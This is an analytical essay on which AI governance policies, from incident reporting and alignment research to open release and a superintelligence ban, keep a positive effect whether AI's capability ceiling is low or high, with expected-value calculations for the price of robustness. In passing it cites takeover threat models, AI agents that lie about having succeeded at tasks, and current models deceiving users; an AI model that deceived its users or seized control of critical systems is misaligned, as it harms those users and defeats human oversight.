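A ranking like the one in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues shows which measures help in the most crises, but not whether a measure that helps under one ceiling does harm under the other. Few people have checked individual AI policies for that.

### Twenty options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has come closest. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, which dates from about February 2026, its staff collected more than forty policy options and judged each against five futures:

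- Plateau, in which progress slows because data run short and AI agents stay unreliable;
- Big AI, in which progress continues but a few firms control it;
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete and neglect safety;
- Diplomacy, in which an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate;
- Takeoff, in which AI fully automates AI research.

Working separately, seven staff members scored each option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political prospects and difficulty, and noted the futures in which it would be especially valuable or counterproductive. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. The table shows CFG's verdicts on three of them.

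| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | valuable, lower stakes | important | essential | vital | essential |
| Fund basic safety science | valuable, less urgent | important | critical | highly valuable | essential |
| Create special zones for AI data centres | valuable | essential | critical | important | critical |

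CFG acknowledges that the same policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. But none of the published verdicts on the twenty options is negative, and the weakest are phrases such as "less relevant". The table therefore shows how the size of a benefit varies, but gives little evidence about sign reversals. The options CFG dropped would be more informative, since some of them presumably did badly in at least one future.

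The verdicts are also the judgement of seven colleagues, and CFG calls the scores indicative. Its concluding list of very urgent options doesn't quite match its scorecards. The list includes simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over the chip industry, which scored a level lower, but leaves out hiring experts, which had the top score.

CFG set out to test what would strengthen Europe, which explains the last row of the table. If AI is about to take off, having its own data centres would give Europe more influence. But more computing power in more places might also make a takeoff faster and harder to control, and Bostrom tentatively judged faster hardware progress to be bad. The option may well be robust for Europe, but its sign for everyone else is disputed.

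Plateau also differs from the low-ceiling world that Narayanan and Kapoor now defend, because in Plateau the agents' own failings, rather than outside bottlenecks, hold AI back. CFG did not rate its options for a world where AI is very capable but change is slow.

### A list from both camps

People who disagree about the ceiling are a better test of whether a policy keeps its sign. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind AI 2027. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on six policies:

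- fund research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems behave as people intend, but do not rely on it as the last line of defence;
- keep today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions;
- require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test their systems, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers;
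- build technical expertise in government;
- help useful AI products to spread through the economy;
- watch for a secret intelligence explosion and prevent companies from hiding rapid gains in capability.

Each camp supports these policies on its own assumptions, which is decent evidence that they keep their sign. But that evidence comes from a handful of people, and the list leaves out the policies they disagree on most, such as licensing and open release.

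The group also jointly forecast that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to "independently discover new science". The second prediction failed more than two years early, when AI produced proofs in October and November 2026, including one of the Riemann hypothesis.

Most of the shared policies did not depend on how high the ceiling on AI capabilities is. Government expertise and disclosure are more valuable if AI can make discoveries. The argument against letting AI run critical systems is that we have no assurance it is aligned, and an AI's ability to produce a mathematical proof does not provide that assurance.

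Spreading AI through the economy is the exception. The group is optimistic about this and also agrees that AI will remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top human experts can, faster and more cheaply. In the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Anyone who shares that forecast has less time in which wide deployment looks safe. Narayanan expects no sudden break, so he has much less reason to change his mind about wide deployment.

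Agreement of this kind is fairly new. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. He found "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue", or even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. When a reader suggested that making governments better informed would surely help, Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus on that either, though some of the people who disagreed thought it was unimportant rather than harmful.

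Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to measure opinion more systematically. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), it wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 to ask how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 goals. It received 107 replies. The organisation limits what readers may pass on about the results, so the results have done little to settle the public argument. One of the researchers later pointed out that the survey also predates ChatGPT.

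Experts agreed much more about what companies should do. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues questioned 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023. The experts overwhelmingly supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. These practices may have attracted so much support because a person can support an audit without any view on whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

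The rest of this comparison covers six groups of policies. For each group, it considers the effect under low and high ceilings and the most likely way the policies could backfire, a problem DiGiovanni calls a lack of implementation robustness. Nobody has measured most of these effects, so the verdicts depend on how good the arguments are.

### Transparency and incident reporting

Two American states have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

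In a low-ceiling world, such reports would help regulators and researchers learn from ordinary failures. The main burden is paperwork, and New York's revenue threshold spares small firms most of it. In a high-ceiling world, disclosure could reveal that a company had automated its own research while there was still time to respond, though fifteen days might be too long to wait. The maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so a company with a lot to hide might choose to pay it rather than disclose.

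These laws are most likely to backfire by falsely reassuring legislators, who may assume that a company with a published framework is safe and put off stronger measures. In a high-ceiling world, a report of a breakthrough might also encourage rivals to race. That danger seems smaller, since rivals usually find out soon anyway, and secrecy would leave the public as the last to know. Transparency therefore looks mildly positive in both worlds.

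The two camps' agreement that some interventions would help has not led to much federal action. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the government has taken no concrete steps even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

### Government expertise and evaluation

Officials who know little about AI can't tell good advice from bad. CFG gives the example of a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that did not mention large language models. Britain, by contrast, brought former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff into its AI Security Institute within months.

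In a low-ceiling world, experts would help governments buy AI sensibly and write rules that firms can follow. In a high-ceiling world, they would have to judge whether a system is safe to release, and perhaps whether another country is keeping its promises. Their tests would miss some dangers. The joint statement predicts that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often fail to detect.

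The obvious risk of government hiring is regulatory capture, because the best candidates come from the companies that the government has to regulate, and many will want to go back. CFG recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period between jobs. Capture would do harm whether the ceiling is low or high, but probably less harm than the government would do by relying on the companies for all its information.

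Another danger in the high-ceiling world is that a government that understands how powerful AI could become might decide to try to build it first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". But he reached that view without a large staff of AI experts, and such a staff could at least tell a president what might go wrong. Expertise probably keeps its positive sign, though its value depends heavily on whether officials have the authority to act on what they learn.

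### Alignment research

Alignment research has some value even if nobody can build a superintelligence. The joint statement's signatories think that an AI asked to book a flight in 2029 may still fail and then lie that it succeeded. Making such systems dependable would be worth money to their users. The work is also cheap, since only 2 per cent of AI research is about safety, according to an estimate cited by CFG.

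In a high-ceiling world, alignment might determine the entire outcome. Both camps think alignment helps, but they disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other ways of controlling AI to provide much of the protection. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would leave alignment as the main protection.

Alignment research can backfire by making AI more useful. CFG says safety research often makes companies more competitive and counts this as an advantage, which it is in a low-ceiling world. In a high-ceiling world, the same effect could bring the danger sooner, as Bostrom warned. The total effect may still be good, but that depends on which research people fund. In 2021, Muehlhauser counted "particular lines" of alignment research, not the whole field, among the few goals clearly worth pursuing.

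An AI that reliably obeys its owners also gives them more power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that if a company built an aligned superintelligence today, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that alignment is very hard. They also object to the hope that AI systems will soon solve alignment themselves, because early systems might not be clever enough, more capable ones might be too dangerous to use, and companies could use this hope to justify continuing to race.

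These are good reasons to combine alignment research with limits on who controls AI. They are weaker reasons to do less alignment research, because people could still oppose a small group that controlled an obedient AI but might be unable to oppose a superintelligence that obeyed nobody. Sceptics such as DiGiovanni would not accept even this, since they doubt that anyone can compare such distant futures. Over a few decades, alignment research looks positive whether the ceiling is low or high.

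### Cyber and biological defence

Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The transition to the internet was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids.

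They point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now. These measures would help even against an attacker who never used AI, so their value in a low-ceiling world is hard to dispute.

Scher and colleagues argue that defence will be inadequate in a high-ceiling world. They say some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack critical systems that nobody has yet used AI to secure. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that no one has prepared for. These points seem plausible, but they limit how much defence can achieve without making it harmful.

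Defence could do harm if it relied on giving AI too much control. CFG wants AI to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, because attacks now come too fast for human defenders. It admits that a badly configured or compromised defensive system would itself be a valuable target. The joint statement opposes giving today's AI autonomous control over critical systems. The two recommendations are hard to combine, because waiting for a person's approval would lose much of the defensive AI's speed, while letting it act without approval would give it the access that a misaligned system would need.

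A mistake might cause a power cut in a low-ceiling world, and could do much worse in a high-ceiling one. Governments can avoid most of this risk by using AI to find flaws in advance and having people approve the repairs. Defence done this way keeps its sign, and it is probably the most valuable of the six groups if the ceiling is low.

### Restricting access and releasing models openly

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their May 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI and jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

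Kapoor and Narayanan's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Preventing their spread has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has partly worked because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. They now spell out the harsh enforcement they had warned of earlier, with controls that would start with open models and paid access and eventually cover what researchers may publish.

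They also worry about the precedent, because other powerful digital technologies will follow AI. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The best reply comes from Scher and colleagues, although they wrote it six months before the essay. They see a physical bottleneck in the thousands of expensive, specialised chips needed to train a leading model, which few companies can make. The short gap between open and closed models also reflects the fact that everyone is still training models. They accept that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A restriction that also bound China and other countries could last much longer.

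The reply is more convincing for chips than for know-how. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that today takes a training run 100 times the monitoring threshold could be reached below the threshold in a little over four years. They conclude that governments would have to restrict research as well, and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan predict much the same escalation. The two sides largely agree on what lasting restriction would require, but disagree about whether the danger justifies it.

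They also address different dangers. The May essay is about criminals and hostile states misusing AI, and resilience is a reasonable answer to that. Scher and colleagues mainly fear an AI that takes over on its own initiative. Screening DNA orders and fixing software flaws would make a takeover harder, but the essay gives no reason to think they would stop a superintelligence.

Whether a restriction helps or harms depends partly on how long it lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan think limited access might help in the short run, and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They regard controls on chip exports as a modest intervention. A delay of a few months, with defenders getting access first, could therefore be mildly positive under both low and high ceilings. Long-term licensing changes sign between the two, and even under a high ceiling it would provide years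 of safety only if other countries joined in. If the short delay goes wrong, it will most likely be because officials keep renewing it.

Open release reverses the other way, from helpful under a low ceiling to harmful under a high one, though it does some harm even under a low ceiling. CFG wants Europe to have open models, but it notes that anyone can cheaply remove their safeguards, and it expects misuse to grow in Plateau as they spread. It therefore proposes research on safeguards that survive tampering. Success would make open release safer in both worlds, though CFG concedes that full protection may be technically impossible. In a high-ceiling world, the most likely failure is that someone releases a model before discovering what it can do.

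### A halt or a ban

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades. They base its limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Size of the training run, or number of chips | Rule in the proposed treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
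| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 16 leading chips in one place (about $500,000 in 2025) | Monitored facilities only |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the prohibited amount. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and possibly more forceful action.

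In a high-ceiling world, a treaty that held could prevent the worst outcome. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction from any other technology. They admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, end America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. But they argue that the present race carries a far greater risk of tyranny, since a few people might gain control of a superintelligence. That comparison only works if a superintelligence is possible.

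If the ceiling is low, the halt does harm for as long as it lasts. Scher and colleagues think it would still reduce unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, so people who don't fear a takeover might support it. But governments have less drastic ways to deal with all three. The proposed conditions for ending the halt include a long record of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse, but not evidence that AI's effects are limited. The treaty would also stop people from training the systems that could provide such evidence, so a mistaken halt might continue for decades without anyone discovering the mistake.

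The treaty could also backfire in a high-ceiling world. Because the chips would still exist, a country that left the treaty might be able to build a superintelligence before others could intervene. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using AI. They also foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the treaty and start their own.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it has little chance in a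 Republican Congress. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban.

The bill could do harm even in a low-ceiling world, because it would ban systems that could exist there. Its definitions cover any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which a system could do without being able to transform the world. The bill would also ban "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, support part of that criticism when they write that current models lie to their users despite their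 developers' efforts.

Congress could narrow the ban to systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity, which is the other half of the bill's definition. In a low-ceiling world no such system would exist, so the ban itself would do almost no harm. In a high-ceiling world it might come too late, because Scher and colleagues think that people have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and nobody can predict exactly when that will happen. An effective ban therefore needs a safety margin, and that margin would do harm if the ceiling turned out to be low.

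The bill's value in a high-ceiling world is also disputed. It tells the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. If the pause gained only the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate, it might mainly give the lead to a Chinese company. Supporters could answer that a country that has stopped its own companies is better placed to ask others to do the same.

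### Stable, reversing and disputed signs

The table splits the last two groups because a short delay and a long restriction have different effects, and so do a treaty and a law in one country.

| Policy | Low-ceiling world | High-ceiling world | Likeliest way to backfire | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Small benefit | Small benefit unless officials can act on it | False reassurance | Stable |
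| Government expertise and evaluation | Moderate benefit | Moderate benefit | Capture by the companies | Stable |
| Alignment research | Moderate benefit | Possibly decisive | Faster progress towards dangerous AI | Stable over decades, disputed beyond that |
| Cyber and biological defence | Large benefit | Useful but possibly inadequate | AI gains control of critical systems | Stable if people keep control |
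| Short delay before release | Small benefit | Small benefit | Officials make it permanent | Probably stable |
| Long-term restriction of access | Harm | Large benefit if other countries join | A few firms or officials gain too much power | Reverses |
| Open release | Benefit, with some misuse | Serious harm | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Reverses |
| International halt | Harm, perhaps for decades | Very large benefit if it holds | A country breaks out | Reverses |
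| Sanders and Casar's bill | Harm | Disputed | Another country takes the lead | Disputed |

The policies that keep their sign are probably not enough on their own in a high-ceiling world. Transparency and expertise, like the hypothetical early-warning system, achieve little unless someone has the power to stop a dangerous AI. Defence may fail against a far more capable opponent. Alignment research is the only one that could be enough by itself, and nobody knows whether it will succeed in time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues evidently don't expect the list they signed in November 2025 to be enough, since they published Plan A eight months later.

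The stable policies would still matter a good deal as preparation. Scher and colleagues suggest approaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. A government that decided on a halt would also need inspectors who understood AI chips and training runs, and hiring them would take time. CFG estimates that security clearances alone can take 6 to 18 months for recruits from industry.

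## What robustness costs in expected value

A government that adopted only the policies with a stable sign would forgo whatever the contested ones might have achieved. The price of robustness measures that loss. It is the expected value given up, under stated probabilities, by choosing the robust action over the one with the highest expected value:

price of robustness = highest expected value of any available action − expected value of the robust action

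### The price in the payoff table

In the invented table, reporting has the highest expected value when p, the probability of the high-ceiling world, is between the break-even values of 0.20 and about 0.27, so choosing it then gives up nothing. When p is 0.5, restriction is worth 40 and reporting 15, so choosing reporting gives up 25. When p is 0.1, open release is worth 21 and reporting 11, so choosing reporting gives up 10.

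Reporting's regret is 20 in the low-ceiling world and 80 in the high-ceiling one. At even odds these average 50, twice the expected value lost by choosing reporting. The average is higher because regret compares reporting with the best action for each world, while someone choosing today has to pick one action for both. People who treat average regret as the expected value lost to caution therefore overstate the loss.

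A government can give up less expected value by mixing actions. Suppose it puts a third of its effort into restriction and two-thirds into reporting. In the low-ceiling world, the harm from restriction cancels the benefit of reporting, so the mixture is worth 0. In the high-ceiling world, it is worth about 46.7. At even odds its expected value is 23.3, so the government gives up about 16.7 instead of 25 and still does no net harm in either world.

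| Probability of the high-ceiling world | Best action and its expected value | Price of reporting | Price of the mixture | Price of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Open release, 21 | 10 | 16.3 | 29 |
| 0.25 | Reporting, 12.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Restriction, 40 | 25 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Restriction, 88 | 69 | 46 | 0 |

The mixture is particularly useful to people who can't agree on p. Suppose one official puts p at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.5. By the first official's estimate, restriction loses 29 in expected value, and by the second's, reporting loses 25. The mixture loses no more than 17 by either estimate.

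This calculation assumes that effects scale with effort, so that a third of a restriction does a third of the harm and a third of the good. That is doubtful for restrictions on access to powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to compromise because a partial restriction might entrench the largest firms without containing a superintelligence. If a third of a restriction did a third of the harm and no good, the mixture would be worth 6.7 at even odds, less than reporting alone. For the mixture to match reporting, the partial restriction would have to deliver at least a sixth of the benefit of a full one.

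Research spending usually has diminishing returns, because the best projects get money first. One model of AI safety funding, described below, assumes that a fifth of the research budget produces about 60 per cent of the progress. If returns diminish that quickly, a funder who splits money between preparing for two scenarios loses little progress in either.

The mixture also assumes that effort is limited, so that more restriction means less reporting. That is reasonable for money and officials' time, but a legislature can pass both a reporting law and a restriction law. If the values of the two policies add, full reporting and full restriction together have an expected value of 55 at even odds, and leaving out restriction lowers it by 40. Full reporting with a half-strength restriction is worth 0 in the low-ceiling world and 70 in the high-ceiling one, an average of 35. That is 20 less than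 both policies at full strength, but it does no harm in either world, again provided that half a restriction has half the effect.

### Why harmless policies tend to be small

The no-regret test ignores the size of a policy's benefits, and it also rules out many of the policies with large benefits. A policy with a large effect usually changes something basic, such as who may train a powerful model. Restrictions could contain a superintelligence because they stop people from using AI as they choose, which is also why they do harm in a low-ceiling world. Reporting requirements leave companies free to do most of what they had planned, so they can do less good or harm.

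Doss-Gollin repeats a warning that Matalas and Fiering gave water planners in 1977. A design that pays 2 in every scenario scores well on maximin but may not be the best in any of them. If a flat design that gains $2 million at every sea level were added to his example of three dikes, maximin would choose it over the medium dike, because its worst outcome is a gain of $2 million instead of $1 million. If the three sea levels are equally likely, the high dike gains $3 million on average, the medium dike about $2.7 million and the flat design $2 million. Compared with the high dike, the medium dike therefore gives up about $0.3 million in expected value, while the more cautious flat design gives up $1 million, about three times as much.

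Some policies, such as alignment research, avoid the usual trade-off between robustness and expected value. A government looking for robust options should search for more of them before it accepts a large loss in expected value.

The expected value lost by choosing reporting over restriction also grows with the stakes of the extreme scenario. If restriction is worth H in the high-ceiling world, and p is high enough for restriction to be the best choice, the loss is pH + 10p − 30. When p is 0.5, this is 25 if H is 100 and 475 if H is 1,000. Anyone who counts every future life lost to extinction will therefore find that no-regret policies give up a huge amount of expected value, unless those policies also prevent a good share of the extinction risk.

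Higher stakes in the low-ceiling world can have the opposite effect. If restriction did 100 units of harm there instead of 20, its expected value at even odds would be 0. Reporting would then have the highest expected value, so choosing it for its robustness would sacrifice nothing.

### Prices in engineering, lakes and climate policy

Other fields have better data. "The Price of Robustness", a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim on optimisation with uncertain inputs, includes an example in which a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item may weigh up to 10 per cent more or less than expected. Guarding against every item being at its heaviest reduces the value of the load by 5.5 per cent. Guarding against about 37 items being at their heaviest reduces it by 1.5 per cent and leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding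 the limit.

Robustness sacrifices little expected value there because the errors are independent and rarely all go in the same direction. Uncertainty about the capability ceiling doesn't average out, because if the ceiling is lower than a government expected, every policy that depends on a high ceiling underperforms at once.

Threshold problems are a closer comparison. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used the imaginary lake town from Lempert's lecture, where too much pollution could turn the lake permanently cloudy. They compared the plan with the highest expected utility, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness. The three versions are giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, seeking acceptable results across many futures, and keeping options open.

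The three definitions of robustness led to similar plans, but those plans did not necessarily match the optimum. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust plan may be preferable if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from the university course ENGS 199.20, rebuilds the model and quantifies the trade-off. Evidence from nearby lakes suggests that the threshold is about 0.8 on a scale of phosphorus concentration, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. One plan is based on this estimate and allows a good deal of pollution from the start. A more cautious plan allows almost none at first and keeps a safety margin about twice as large. The exercise runs 100 simulations of each plan, each covering 100 years.

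| True threshold | Value of the trusting plan | Value of the cautious plan | Gain from caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, so the lake is as sturdy as hoped | 15.2 | 7.3 | −8.0 |
| 0.3, so the estimate was badly wrong | −310.8 | −17.4 | +293.4 |

The cautious plan gives up about half the town's gains if the lake is sturdy, but saves nearly 37 times that amount if the lake is fragile. With only these two possibilities, the cautious plan has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a fragile lake is above 2.6 per cent. A town that is 95 per cent confident in its scientists when they say the lake is sturdy should therefore still choose the cautious plan, without any special rule for deep uncertainty.

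These numbers come from the exercise, whose author could not fully reproduce the original results and guessed the details of the cautious plan from a chart. Comparing only two plans also exaggerates the trade-off, since a plan between them might give up less in a sturdy lake and still avoid most of the damage in a fragile one. This is why Lempert and Collins stress having enough options.

The expected value lost by choosing a robust policy can also rise sharply. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) used DICE, a model of the climate and the world economy, to compare policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It added the possibility that warming would shut down a major system of Atlantic currents, and tested policies in 2,662 equally likely futures. On its scale, 0 and 100 are the worst and best results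 the world could expect if it did nothing about emissions.

McInerney and colleagues then varied the relative weight the policy gave to the average result and to the worst 1 per cent of results. The policy with the best average cut emissions by about 15 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2100. The policy that did best in the worst 1 per cent of futures cut them by more than 20 per cent at first and by about 80 per cent in 2100. Across all the policies, the average result stayed between 86 and 89, while the average for the worst 1 per cent of futures ranged from about 45 to the low 60s.

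Most of that protection lowered the average only slightly. Near the cautious end, however, the average fell steeply for very small improvements in the worst cases. A decision maker could sensibly stop just before that point and still get most of the benefit, but someone following a strict worst-case rule would not stop there.

The estimate of how much expected value a cautious climate policy gives up is only as reliable as the model behind it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes later work that added five interacting tipping points, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, to a model of this kind. The estimated damage from an additional tonne of carbon at the start of the modelled period rose nearly eightfold. The policy that maximises expected value would then be much stricter, so a cautious policy would give up less expected value than it had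 seemed to.

The lake and climate results don't clearly favour no-regret AI policies, because "robust" means something different in them. The robust lake plan prevents the catastrophe, and the robust climate policy cuts emissions faster than the optimum. Each gives up a little in ordinary futures to avoid a disaster in the extreme one. Choosing reporting over restriction does roughly the reverse, since it gains 30 in the low-ceiling world and gives up 80 in the high-ceiling one, where the catastrophe would happen. Supporters of restriction could therefore cite the lake at least as easily as supporters of reporting. Supporters of reporting would answer that restriction, unlike the cautious lake plan, can do serious damage of its own.

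### A model of spending on AI risk

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to calculate robust choices for AI safety. It models a single funder who controls all philanthropic money for AI risk and wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save. Savings grow, but AGI might arrive before the funder has spent them. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

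The best spending schedule depended heavily on when AGI would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. If the problem was hard and the median arrival date was 2030, the funder should spend about 35 per cent of its capital a year in the first decade. Moving the median to 2050 lowered the best rate to about 5 or 6 per cent. Cook and Corlouer estimated actual spending at no more than about 3 per cent.

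A month later Cook added a search for robust schedules. He drew nearly all the inputs from probability distributions instead of fixing them, then looked for the schedule that did best across the draws. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best schedule with one change was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. Although Cook calls these schedules "robust", his method is close to maximising expected value under a wider set of assumptions.

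In their original results, Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule for each case with spending 4 per cent every year, the lower end of the robust range, split evenly between research and influence. The table converts their comparison into the share of the best schedule's value that the fixed rate keeps. These shares are upper limits, because the search may have missed better schedules.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
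|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 84% | 89% |
| Medium | 72% | 87% | 89% |
| Hard | 89% | 94% | 98% |

The losses are moderate and largest if AGI comes early. Each loss is a regret because it compares the fixed rate with a schedule designed for a known date and difficulty. The loss due to robustness itself is measured against the best schedule for someone who doesn't know the date, and it would be smaller on average.

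These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth he counted as available to effective altruists belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. In the EA Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one commenter noted that in an alternative version the most intense work began only after the most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this counted against that model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which recommended spending never exceeded 5 per cent a year, even with aggressive timelines, but it states that the model is not correct.

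There is a deeper reason why we can't use the model to work out how much expected value a robust AI policy gives up. Cook and Corlouer point out that worlds in which AGI goes well whatever the funder does have no effect on the best schedule. A low-ceiling world is much like that, since nobody in it needs protection from a superintelligence. Leaving it out is harmless when choosing the timing of grants, because the worst result is wasted money. It would be a serious mistake when evaluating a policy such as restriction, which helps in some worlds and does harm in others.

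*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a more recent working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models spending by a whole society. It starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers will spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most scenarios, the model justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI.

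By the same figures, a precaution that costs 1 per cent of GDP, or a little under $1,000 per person, breaks even if it lowers the risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points. That is a small reduction to achieve if the precaution works and the danger is real. But a halt to AI development might cost far more than 1 per cent of GDP in a low-ceiling world, and $1,000 per person spent on research that has no effect is lost.

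### When robustness is free or better than free

All these calculations treat the estimates as correct on average. Even when that is true of each estimate separately, it isn't true of the highest one. Suppose a government compares ten policies that are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 15 on average, because choosing the highest tends to select a policy whose value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

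The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar policies, and to move noisier estimates further. If that average is 0, the corrected value is the estimate multiplied by τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the policies' true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error.

Suppose τ is 20. Restriction has an estimated value of 40 at even odds in the table, but few governments have tried anything like it, so let σ be 40. The multiplier is then 0.2 and the corrected value is 8. Reporting has an estimated value of 15, and we know more about it because other industries report their accidents, so let σ be 5, which gives a corrected value of about 14. Reporting looked 25 units worse than restriction before the correction and is about 6 units better after it, so choosing the robust option raises expected value in this example.

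The ranking changes only because the more attractive option is also much noisier. If both estimates had an error of 40, they would shrink to 8 and 3, and restriction would still be ahead. If the other option's error stays as it was in the example, restriction falls behind once its own error exceeds about 27.

The result also depends on τ. Someone who thinks AI policies can matter enormously might set τ at 80. Restriction is then worth 32 after the correction and wins easily. The dispute about the ceiling therefore becomes a dispute about how much policies of this kind usually achieve.

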